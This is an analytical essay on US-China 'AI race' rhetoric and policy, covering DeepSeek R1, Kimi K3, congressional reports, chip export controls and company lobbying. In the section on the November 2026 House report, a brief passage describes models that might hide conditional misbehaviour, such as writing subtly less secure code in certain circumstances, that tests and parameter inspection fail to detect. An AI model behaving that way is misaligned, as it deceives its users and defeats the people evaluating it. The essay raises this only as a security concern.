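In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race reuses old racial fears. The "Yellow Peril" was a nineteenth-century European and American fantasy of Asian hordes overrunning the West. "Techno-Orientalism" is a later version that portrays Asian people as both robotic and frighteningly good with machines. McInerney followed news coverage through daily alerts in 2022 and 2023 and analysed its language.

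Some American descriptions of AI competition relied on generalizations about culture and religion. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked as a correspondent for Schmidt's commission, traced China's AI advantage to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that the United States would use military AI more ethically because it was "a Judeo-Christian society".

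McInerney also compares the present with the 1980s, when Americans feared Japanese technology. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so its form of government can't explain the hostility. In 1982 two white car workers in Detroit blamed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, for lost jobs in the industry and beat him to death.

The modern parallel is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. An MIT Technology Review investigation found that 88 percent of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage. That percentage doesn't prove profiling, because a campaign against Chinese espionage might charge many people of Chinese heritage even without bias. But the investigation also found that the campaign had drifted from espionage to cases with almost any connection to China, which is harder to defend.

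The article shows that this imagery exists but not how common it was, because McInerney selected examples rather than counting them across the coverage. Much of the vocabulary, such as "Sputnik moment", "arms race" and "Manhattan Project", comes instead from rivalries with the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that the cold war description came largely from officials and policy analysts who treated AI as a security matter because the same systems have civilian and military uses. That reasoning would have made AI from any powerful rival look threatening.

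The usual reply to McInerney is that worry about the Chinese state doesn't depend on this imagery. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent. These claims are about a government's actions and would be just as serious if made about a European government. McInerney largely agrees, calling criticism of the party's authoritarian rule and state violence legitimate. The article advises writers to explain Chinese policies by politics and economics rather than by culture, and to stop treating people of Chinese descent as extensions of Beijing.

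The two kinds of claim are often easy to tell apart in practice, because a reader can look up whether Beijing requires chatbots to uphold socialist values but not whether Confucianism made China's 1.4 billion people docile.

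## How did Washington and Beijing react to DeepSeek and later breakthroughs?

American politicians reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model on 27 January 2025, a week after its release and the day the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Chinese state media, which had played down Ke Jie's defeat in 2017, celebrated R1 as proof that American chip controls had failed. By late 2026 some of the worry in Washington had moved from China's use of American technology to American companies' use of Chinese models.

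### How R1 became a milestone

DeepSeek came to AI from quantitative finance. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that few people in the West had heard of it six months earlier. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek said that R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and cost much less, according to *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025), an article on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times.

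Xinmin Weekly pointed out that DeepSeek had been releasing models for a year, though many Chinese writers said it had come out of nowhere. DeepSeek's second model was so cheap that people had called it "the Pinduoduo of AI", after a Chinese discount-shopping site. On 26 December 2024 the company released V3, which it said cost a now-famous $5.58 million to train. Xinmin Weekly compared this with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's figure left out all its earlier research, so the real gap may have been much smaller.

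The figure had therefore been public for a month before most politicians mentioned it. Then DeepSeek's success became visible to ordinary people. Over the weekend of 25 January its app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported. This was the largest one-day loss of value for any American company, more than double the previous record, which was also Nvidia's. Broadcom, another chip company, lost $200 billion.

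Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Analysts at the financial firm Cantor thought AI companies would instead end up wanting more computing power. The rush to build data centres since then suggests they were right.

### Schumer's Sputnik and Trump's "positive"

The Sputnik comparison came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) describes as a White House adviser. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated it on the Senate floor on 27 January, referring to "today's announcement from China" (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, so the news that day was the fall in share prices.

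Schumer gave a longer speech on the subject, apparently the next day, which the party published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", and that DeepSeek was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first. His remarks combined three of the meanings of "race", as economic competition, as military competition and as a contest with a finish line. He also said that the app had topped the download chart within hours of DeepSeek's announcement, but it had actually taken most of a week.

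Schumer asked for laws and investment but did not name a bill or an amount. He said the announcement was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, so he already had an agenda that the announcement could support.

Trump spoke about DeepSeek on the evening of the 27th, at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami. People remember his remark that it "should be a wake-up call for our industries". But the DeepSeek passage takes up less than one of the twenty pages in the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), and in it Trump repeatedly calls the cheaper method "a positive", reasoning that American companies could use it too and get the same result for less money. He also doubted the story, adding "if it's fact and if it's true".

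The two leaders described different kinds of competition. Schumer treated a Chinese gain as an American loss, while Trump talked more like a businessman who has learned that a competitor found a cheaper supplier. Trump still wanted to win, though, and promised to "dominate the future". Republicans were also divided. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI* (2025) contrasted Trump's comments with an attack on China by Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House.

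Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that DeepSeek showed "the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had revoked the order the week before, so Sacks was using DeepSeek to defend a decision already made.

### What did the House committee accuse DeepSeek of?

The most detailed American response came on 16 April 2025, when the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". It alleged that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model censored its answers as Chinese law required. It also alleged that DeepSeek had probably copied American models and ran on Nvidia chips that the United States restricted.

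The copying accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only an account, not the strong model's parameters. American companies generally forbid competitors from distilling their models, but they can find it hard to tell a distiller from an ordinary heavy user.

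In the report's summary, the members wrote that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. In their press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they presented the copying as a fact. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the same release. The members also claimed there that more than 85 percent of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated to suppress content on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. That figure presumably covers only responses to questions about those subjects, because people ask chatbots about many other things.

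The members also wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. DeepSeek could have bought some of them legally before the restrictions applied. The press release put the number at more than 60,000 and said only that DeepSeek "may" have evaded the controls to get them.

The members quoted an unnamed American AI executive as evidence that China was close behind. The executive put the American lead at about three months, rather than the 18 months that some in the industry claimed. An executive may well know the size of the lead, but may also want Washington to worry about it.

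The House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek recommended wider export controls, better enforcement, and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. The Commerce Department was already imposing new chip restrictions when the report came out, according to the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

### China's story of a failed blockade

Chinese state media drew the opposite lesson from the same chips. Global Times' English-language editorial *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025) argued that American attempts to hold back China's technology were "ultimately doomed to failure". "Small yard, high fence" was the American policy of tightly guarding a limited set of sensitive technologies. The editorial was plainly addressed to foreigners, since it quoted the American economist Tyler Cowen and cited Microsoft's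 chief executive. It ended by proposing that the two countries cooperate on AI ethics, cross-border data and cyberattacks.

Xinmin Weekly made much the same argument to Chinese readers. It wrote that the American restrictions had accidentally set off "reverse innovation", as Chinese companies that couldn't amass computing power learned to do more with what they had.

This is probably partly true, because a company that is short of chips has a good reason to economise. But R1 can't show that the controls failed, because DeepSeek might have built something considerably better with as many chips as it wanted.

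DeepSeek trained R1 on American chips, so it is also odd to call the model a victory over an American blockade. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made weaker so that it could sell them in China under the export rules. Xinmin Weekly wrote that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H100s for V3, and in the same issue listed the H100 among the chips that the United States had banned from export to China. The H100 claim is probably a mistake, since according to other accounts the chips were H800s. If it were true, it would support the House committee's accusation of smuggling better than anything in the committee's own summary.

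None of these articles is authoritative enough to commit the Chinese government to anything. But they show that Chinese editors were much more comfortable with this milestone than with AlphaGo's match at Wuzhen, because this time the winning company was Chinese.

### One chip, four readings

The most direct comparison of these reactions is Liu and Widder's study "AI is Discursive, AI is Material", which they summarise in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). They compared four bodies of text about DeepSeek from the months after R1's release. Two were official, from the US government and Xinhua's website, Xinhuanet, and two came from discussion sites, Reddit in the United States and Zhihu in China.

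They looked for recurring stories and found three, about national sovereignty, scale and openness. They tied these to physical things, respectively a chip, a data centre and a file of model weights, and interpreted what each thing meant to the people writing about it. The Nvidia chip gives the clearest contrast.

American official texts presented chip controls as a constraint on China that was being evaded. The House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Articles on Xinhuanet presented the controls as a failed blockade. One accused the United States of trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Another had celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere", a phrase that Xinmin Weekly corrected ten days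 later.

Ordinary users were less interested in national strategy. On Reddit, people connected the chip mainly with Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek took a more sober view than Xinhua, noting that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, the software used to run programs on Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company that replaced its Nvidia chips would also have to replace or rewrite a lot of code.

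Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create the evidence for one, because officials cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and then cite the results as proof that there is a race. Their best example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made in response to American export controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, did well with it, and members of Congress took this as a reason for more controls. If DeepSeek had done badly, supporters of the controls could have said that they were working. Chinese commentators can likewise treat a success as proof that sanctions fail and a failure as proof that China must become self-reliant.

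Liu and Widder make a similar argument about scale. They say neither government concluded from R1 that countries needed fewer data centres, even though the model seemed to need only a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals used. American officials treated efficient Chinese models as another reason to produce more energy and build faster.

This is a useful account of how the arguments work, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The controls might have been leaking, in which case calling for better enforcement would be sensible even though the reasoning looks circular. Finding out how much the talk of a race affected spending would also require looking at budgets and decisions, not only texts.

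The comparison has other limits. Reddit and Zhihu attract people who like technology, and many Reddit users aren't American. Zhihu has to delete comments that break Chinese rules, so criticism missing there may have been posted and then deleted. The two official sources also differ, since Xinhua publishes news while the American texts include a congressional report written to argue for new policy. Giving each source a single label also hides disagreement within it. For example, Trump's remark that DeepSeek was "a positive" because everyone could save money doesn't fit the idea of a leaking chokepoint.

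Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", and that enthusiasts in both countries know this. Their examples support a weaker claim, because an engineer who points out that DeepSeek depends on CUDA may fully believe in the race and think that China is behind.

### Kimi K3 and the "China team"

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Chen and Gu (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that it had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world. An outside contributor to China Daily wrote in *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) that its test results rivalled those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

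Chen and Gu's article on global governance began by saying that humanity shares one planet and must work together, but it also described Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team" in AI, a phrase that turns competing companies into one national side. Xinmin Weekly had earlier described a "war of a hundred models" in which large Chinese companies fought each other and hardly anyone noticed DeepSeek. Chen and Gu also gave what amounts to a score, including that six of the ten biggest applicants for generative AI patents have their headquarters in China.

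They wrote that the "core industries of the intelligent economy" had passed 1 trillion yuan, the amount the State Council's 2017 plan had set for the core AI industry by 2030. China may therefore have met the target four years early, but "the intelligent economy" is a new label and could easily cover more than the planners had in mind.

President Xi used softer language in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, and he encouraged open source. The speech is a better guide to the government's official position than the Global Times article. It also suited China's interests, since a country whose companies give their models away has little to lose by praising openness. The China Daily contributor presented the policy as a way for poorer countries to avoid depending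 on American technology giants.

Liu and Widder write that Kimi K3, like each major Chinese release since DeepSeek, prompted people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who was winning, but they don't quote an official asking it. The US government took two steps soon afterwards, though neither was necessarily a response to the model. On 4 August officials met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to complete a voluntary framework for overseeing AI. In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

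China Daily sharply criticized the framework in an editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026). The editorial reported that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models for safety under the new arrangement, and described this as an "implicit admission" that the models had become too important to ignore. It argued that Washington was blaming China while letting American companies distil Chinese models, which reversed the accusation Congress had made against DeepSeek.

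The accusation of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks. Moonshot chose to let anyone download its model, whereas the American complaint is that Chinese companies extract answers from models whose owners forbid it. The exemption may not be an admission either, because a voluntary scheme covers companies that agree to take part, and testing a model before its release would be hard without the developer's help. The editorial writers had a stronger complaint about Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor who had alleged that Chinese money was behind opposition to data centres in Utah. He later admitted that he had no evidence, and Fox News apologised on air.

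### Why did two House chairmen object to American companies using Chinese models?

On 20 November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Two Republicans led this report, whereas Moolenaar had presented the 2025 report with his own committee's senior Democrat.

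Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairmen's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and all three had briefed the lawmakers about it.

The chairmen explained this mostly in commercial terms. Their findings, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), said that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen also conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance that the market demanded. These are striking admissions from two China hawks, and they make the word "addicted" hard to justify, because it is normal for a company to buy the cheapest product that works.

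The chairmen made broader claims about copying than the 2025 report, in which the earlier committee had accused one company and called the copying "highly likely". They wrote that "much" of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

They also called open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the world dependent. This claim has some support, since Xi had praised open source in July. But *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), had found that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. It also found that the companies had varied plans for making money, and that nobody yet knew whether those plans would work. If the state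 had been directing a single strategy, the companies' plans would probably have been more alike.

The chairmen's main argument was that Chinese AI would repeat the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it.

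The comparison with Huawei holds in that low prices can outweigh security warnings for years, but it works less well for the cost of removal. Replacing a Huawei antenna means climbing a tower, while a company can often switch models without touching any hardware. Switching gets harder, though, once a company has customised a model and built products around it. The model also runs on the user's own computers, so it need not send any data to China, as DeepSeek's app was first accused of doing.

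The chairmen's last finding raises a more serious worry, that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A model could, for example, write slightly less secure code in certain circumstances. A user could inspect every parameter and still miss this, because nobody can yet read parameters the way a programmer reads code. The same problem applies to American models, although American companies are easier to sue.

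The chairmen wanted to build up American open models, find out which Chinese models were in use, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models. Congress had been considering a bill with a similar aim since September, so the report added to an existing campaign and wasn't a reaction to any single breakthrough. The chairmen themselves said the use it described was hard to track.

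### The mathematical results of late 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and many of the proofs came from the American company OpenAI. It is still unclear how officials in Washington and Beijing responded, though they may have commented.

There are reasons to expect a weaker reaction to the proofs than to DeepSeek. American senators had no foreign rival to point to, as was also true after IBM's chess victory in 1997. Few people can follow a proof, whereas millions could download DeepSeek's app and anyone could understand Nvidia's losses. China did have a foreign rival to point to this time, so a muted response from Beijing would be more surprising than one from Washington.

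Qiushi's warning about an intelligence explosion also appeared in November. The mathematics may have helped prompt it, but the timing alone doesn't show this, and Chinese officials had other reasons to worry about AI that autumn.

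## Does race language change policy and investment?

Talk of an AI race seems to help American officials defend their policies more than it determines which policies they choose. Between 2022 and 2026, two administrations that spoke of a race with China tightened chip export controls, relaxed them and tightened them again. The best evidence that the idea of a race influenced decisions comes from the first controls, which some officials supported because they thought the race had a finish line. The evidence is weakest for private investment in data centres, which companies had commercial reasons to build anyway.

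### How to tell whether the words mattered

An official who blocks a sale and says that America must beat China may mean it, or may have had another reason and mentioned China because the argument works. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington had an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If Sacks is right, a reference to China is weak evidence of why someone wanted a policy, though it may help explain why the policy passed.

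Timing is one clue to whether race language influenced a policy. If a company sought a change in the law before anyone worried about Chinese AI, that worry wasn't its original reason. What officials tell each other in private is better evidence of their reasons than their speeches, which they write to persuade the public. If two governments talk about the race in the same way but adopt opposite policies, something else must account for the difference.

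Experiments can isolate the effect of race language. Researchers give one randomly chosen group a text that describes AI as a race and another group a neutral text, then ask both about policy. But participants are usually members of the public, and a commerce secretary may react differently.

### Why did chip controls tighten, loosen and tighten again?

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. No AI milestone seems to have prompted this, since ChatGPT had not yet been released and Eric Schmidt's commission had asked for tighter controls the year before. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the main work on the restrictions. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission.

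According to Transformer, the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This is the strongest argument that race language affects policy, because that belief gave officials a reason to slow China down even at the cost of billions of dollars in lost sales.

The case that belief in AGI contributed to the chip controls has two weaknesses. In 2022 the Commerce Department publicly justified the controls by citing China's military and surveillance uses of chips, and those concerns could have led to much the same rule without any belief in AGI. Transformer's main funder also financed CSET and the research organisation RAND. The article describes both as influential, so it may overrate them or criticise them too little.

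President Trump's second administration kept the race language but drew a different conclusion from it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". An official who defines winning this way can favour selling chips to China to help the United States win, although an earlier official favoured withholding them for that same reason.

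This helps to explain why Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but there were other reasons. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The US government also gained revenue, because the chips passed through the United States on their way to China and were subject to a 25 percent tariff. In January 2026 it began to review export applications individually, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

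Huang also appealed to the national interest, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The diplomacy, the lobbying and the new idea of winning all pushed policy the same way at the same time, so the dates can't show which mattered most.

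The next change came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to American chips. Chinese companies that can't buy these chips can rent time on them in Malaysia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

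The official reason was that remote computing let Chinese companies get around existing controls, a real gap that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to close. But a scandal also affected the timing. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and saw the Huang affair as an influence on the administration. Officials had probably wanted the rule for some time, and the affair made it harder to put off.

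The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in a joint statement, saying that the Megaspeed investigation had begun in 2024. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, but if he was right, good relations with Beijing took priority over the race for a time.

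The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the halt. By then, Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200.

Officials spoke of a race throughout these four years, so the language alone can't explain why the policy kept changing. But the language may have limited what they could do. The H200 belonged to an older generation of chips, and the United States continued to ban sales of its most advanced chips to China. An administration that had spent years promising to win would have found it awkward to lift that ban.

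### "Winning the Race" and the fight over state laws

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. His campaign platform had already promised to do this on the grounds that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. The White House then asked the public for advice, and on 23 July 2025 it published an action plan called "Winning the Race". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarises the plan's measures. The plan encouraged agencies to remove regulations and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. It also supported safety evaluations, protection against biological threats, and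 research into how AI models work internally.

The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in Congress, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which quotes this remark, argues that race talk makes American politicians less ambitious about regulation. There is plenty of evidence that politicians use the race argument, but less evidence that it changes their votes.

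Senators of both parties had been describing AI as a race with China for years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some senators were worried about children's safety or the rights of their own states. Race language may have helped the moratorium reach the Senate, but it did not win majority support there.

The White House kept opposing state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An order can't cancel state laws on its own, so the administration needed Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for AI legislation (treeofwoe, 2026, *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*).

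In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful models for safety. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, paid for a website with the warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the main reason he gave was different. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

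Officials in Biden's administration also believed in a race, but they still asked developers of powerful models to share their safety test results. China, the supposed rival, regulates its chatbots quite closely. Believing in a race therefore doesn't commit a government to light regulation. The larger change in January 2025 was that a party more opposed to regulation took power.

### Why did the government make Anthropic withdraw its best models?

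On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Users got them back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement in an executive order that month, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

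The American government took a leading American company's best products off the market for nineteen days. A government that cared only about staying ahead would not have done that, so the decision is hard to reconcile with the view that race language always pushes the government towards speed.

Someone who believes in the race could defend the decision. If rivals might misuse or copy a powerful model, keeping it from them could be part of winning, and the legal tool was designed to keep technology from foreigners. But the same belief can justify both releasing a model quickly and withdrawing it, so officials need some other consideration to choose between the two.

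### What companies asked for in the name of beating China

The White House's request for advice in early 2025 produced an unusually clear record of what companies wanted. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that China could benefit from American states' attempts to regulate AI, because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies. OpenAI wanted protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. It counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, though most state bills never become law.

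OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works without permission, under the legal doctrine of fair use. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta argued against export controls on open models, calling such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer.

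*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) sets out the position of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. It warns of "surrendering America's leadership position to other countries, particularly China" unless the rules suit start-ups. It calls for Washington rather than the states to take the lead, and for regulators to punish harmful uses of AI rather than control how companies build models.

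Anthropic (2025) used similar language to ask for more government action. It wanted to stop exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, because the chip was good at generating text, which advanced models do in huge amounts during training. Companies in many countries could order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $40 million worth, without a review, and Anthropic suggested lowering that limit.

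| Company | What it wanted in 2025 | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection from state AI laws, and fair use of copyrighted works | Chinese developers would face neither restriction |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | DeepSeek would otherwise set the world's standard |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal leadership, and no heavy rules on building models | DeepSeek showed that rivals could catch up |
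| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls and government testing of models | Controls would widen the American lead |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America "wins" by sharing its technology |

Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies, and each said its own would help America win. The government shifted between the two positions, restricting the H20 in April 2025, a month after Anthropic's submission, and reversing the decision in July.

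Casey Newton of Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had sought before the company was well known. He also thought that Anthropic was presenting its safety concerns as national security concerns so that the administration would listen. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and that he hosted a podcast for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI.

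Some of the people making these arguments stood to make a lot of money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

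A self-interested argument can still be correct. In its submission, Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company had reason to exaggerate how fast the technology was improving, but the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that it was about right in at least one field. Anthropic also supported requiring companies like itself to test their models if evidence of serious national security risks emerged, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to sell more.

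Aschenbrenner's hedge fund doesn't show that his essay was wrong, either. He may have invested in power and chips because he believed what he had written.

Often the problem is that the claim doesn't justify the request. OpenAI was probably right that Chinese developers would use copyrighted works freely, but that doesn't mean American companies would lose if they had to pay for licences. Their costs would rise, though they had far more money and better chips than their Chinese competitors. Newton called the idea of instant defeat "absurd", which seems fair.

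More than 400 people in the entertainment industry, including the actors Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the administration that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do. They too had a financial interest, since they would be among those paid for the licences.

### How much of the spending comes from the race?

The Pentagon's AI spending is the easiest to connect with worry about China. Its budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The increase was far short of the fivefold one Schmidt's commission had wanted, and it can't all be attributed to the commission, because ChatGPT appeared during the same period.

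Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres with a total power demand of 10 gigawatts. By October it had chosen sites that accounted for nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. That is over $130 billion a year, more than seventy times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI. These figures are for planned spending, but the gap would still be large if many of the projects were cancelled.

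The release of DeepSeek's R1 can't explain Stargate, because OpenAI announced the project the next day, 21 January 2025, when hardly anyone in America was paying attention to the Chinese model. Growing demand is a more obvious explanation. In the October letter that gave these figures, Lehane (2025) wrote that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled since March, from over 400 million to over 800 million. A company growing that fast would want more data centres even if China had no AI industry.

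Chinese AI companies faced the same rivalry as American ones but raised much less money. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers, with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Chinese companies had less capital available and fewer advanced chips to buy. Countries with little hope of winning the race, such as South Korea, are also building data centres on a huge scale.

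Race language is more likely to matter when companies ask the government for help. In his October letter about the "electron gap", Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. OpenAI wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, almost double what the United States had added in 2024. It also asked for tax credits to cover AI data centres, loans and grants for manufacturers, faster environmental reviews, and a national reserve of materials such as copper.

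The comparison makes the United States look weaker than it was. China was building power stations for a country of 1.4 billion people with an enormous manufacturing sector, and AI used only a small part of their output. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average generate much less than their maximum. The United States could still have too little electricity for the AI race, but the gap between the two totals doesn't show how large that shortage would be.

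Anthropic had made a similar request in March, for 50 gigawatts dedicated to AI by 2027. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the government's commitment to faster permits for data centres and power, and noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched the company's own. Lobbying might explain the match, but the administration had been promising since its first day to expand energy production, so it may have needed little persuading.

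### China's own measures

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, a programme the State Council launched in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with AI agents and smart devices reaching more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer calls it China's most comprehensive national AI blueprint and notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its name and method come from the Internet Plus policy of 2015.

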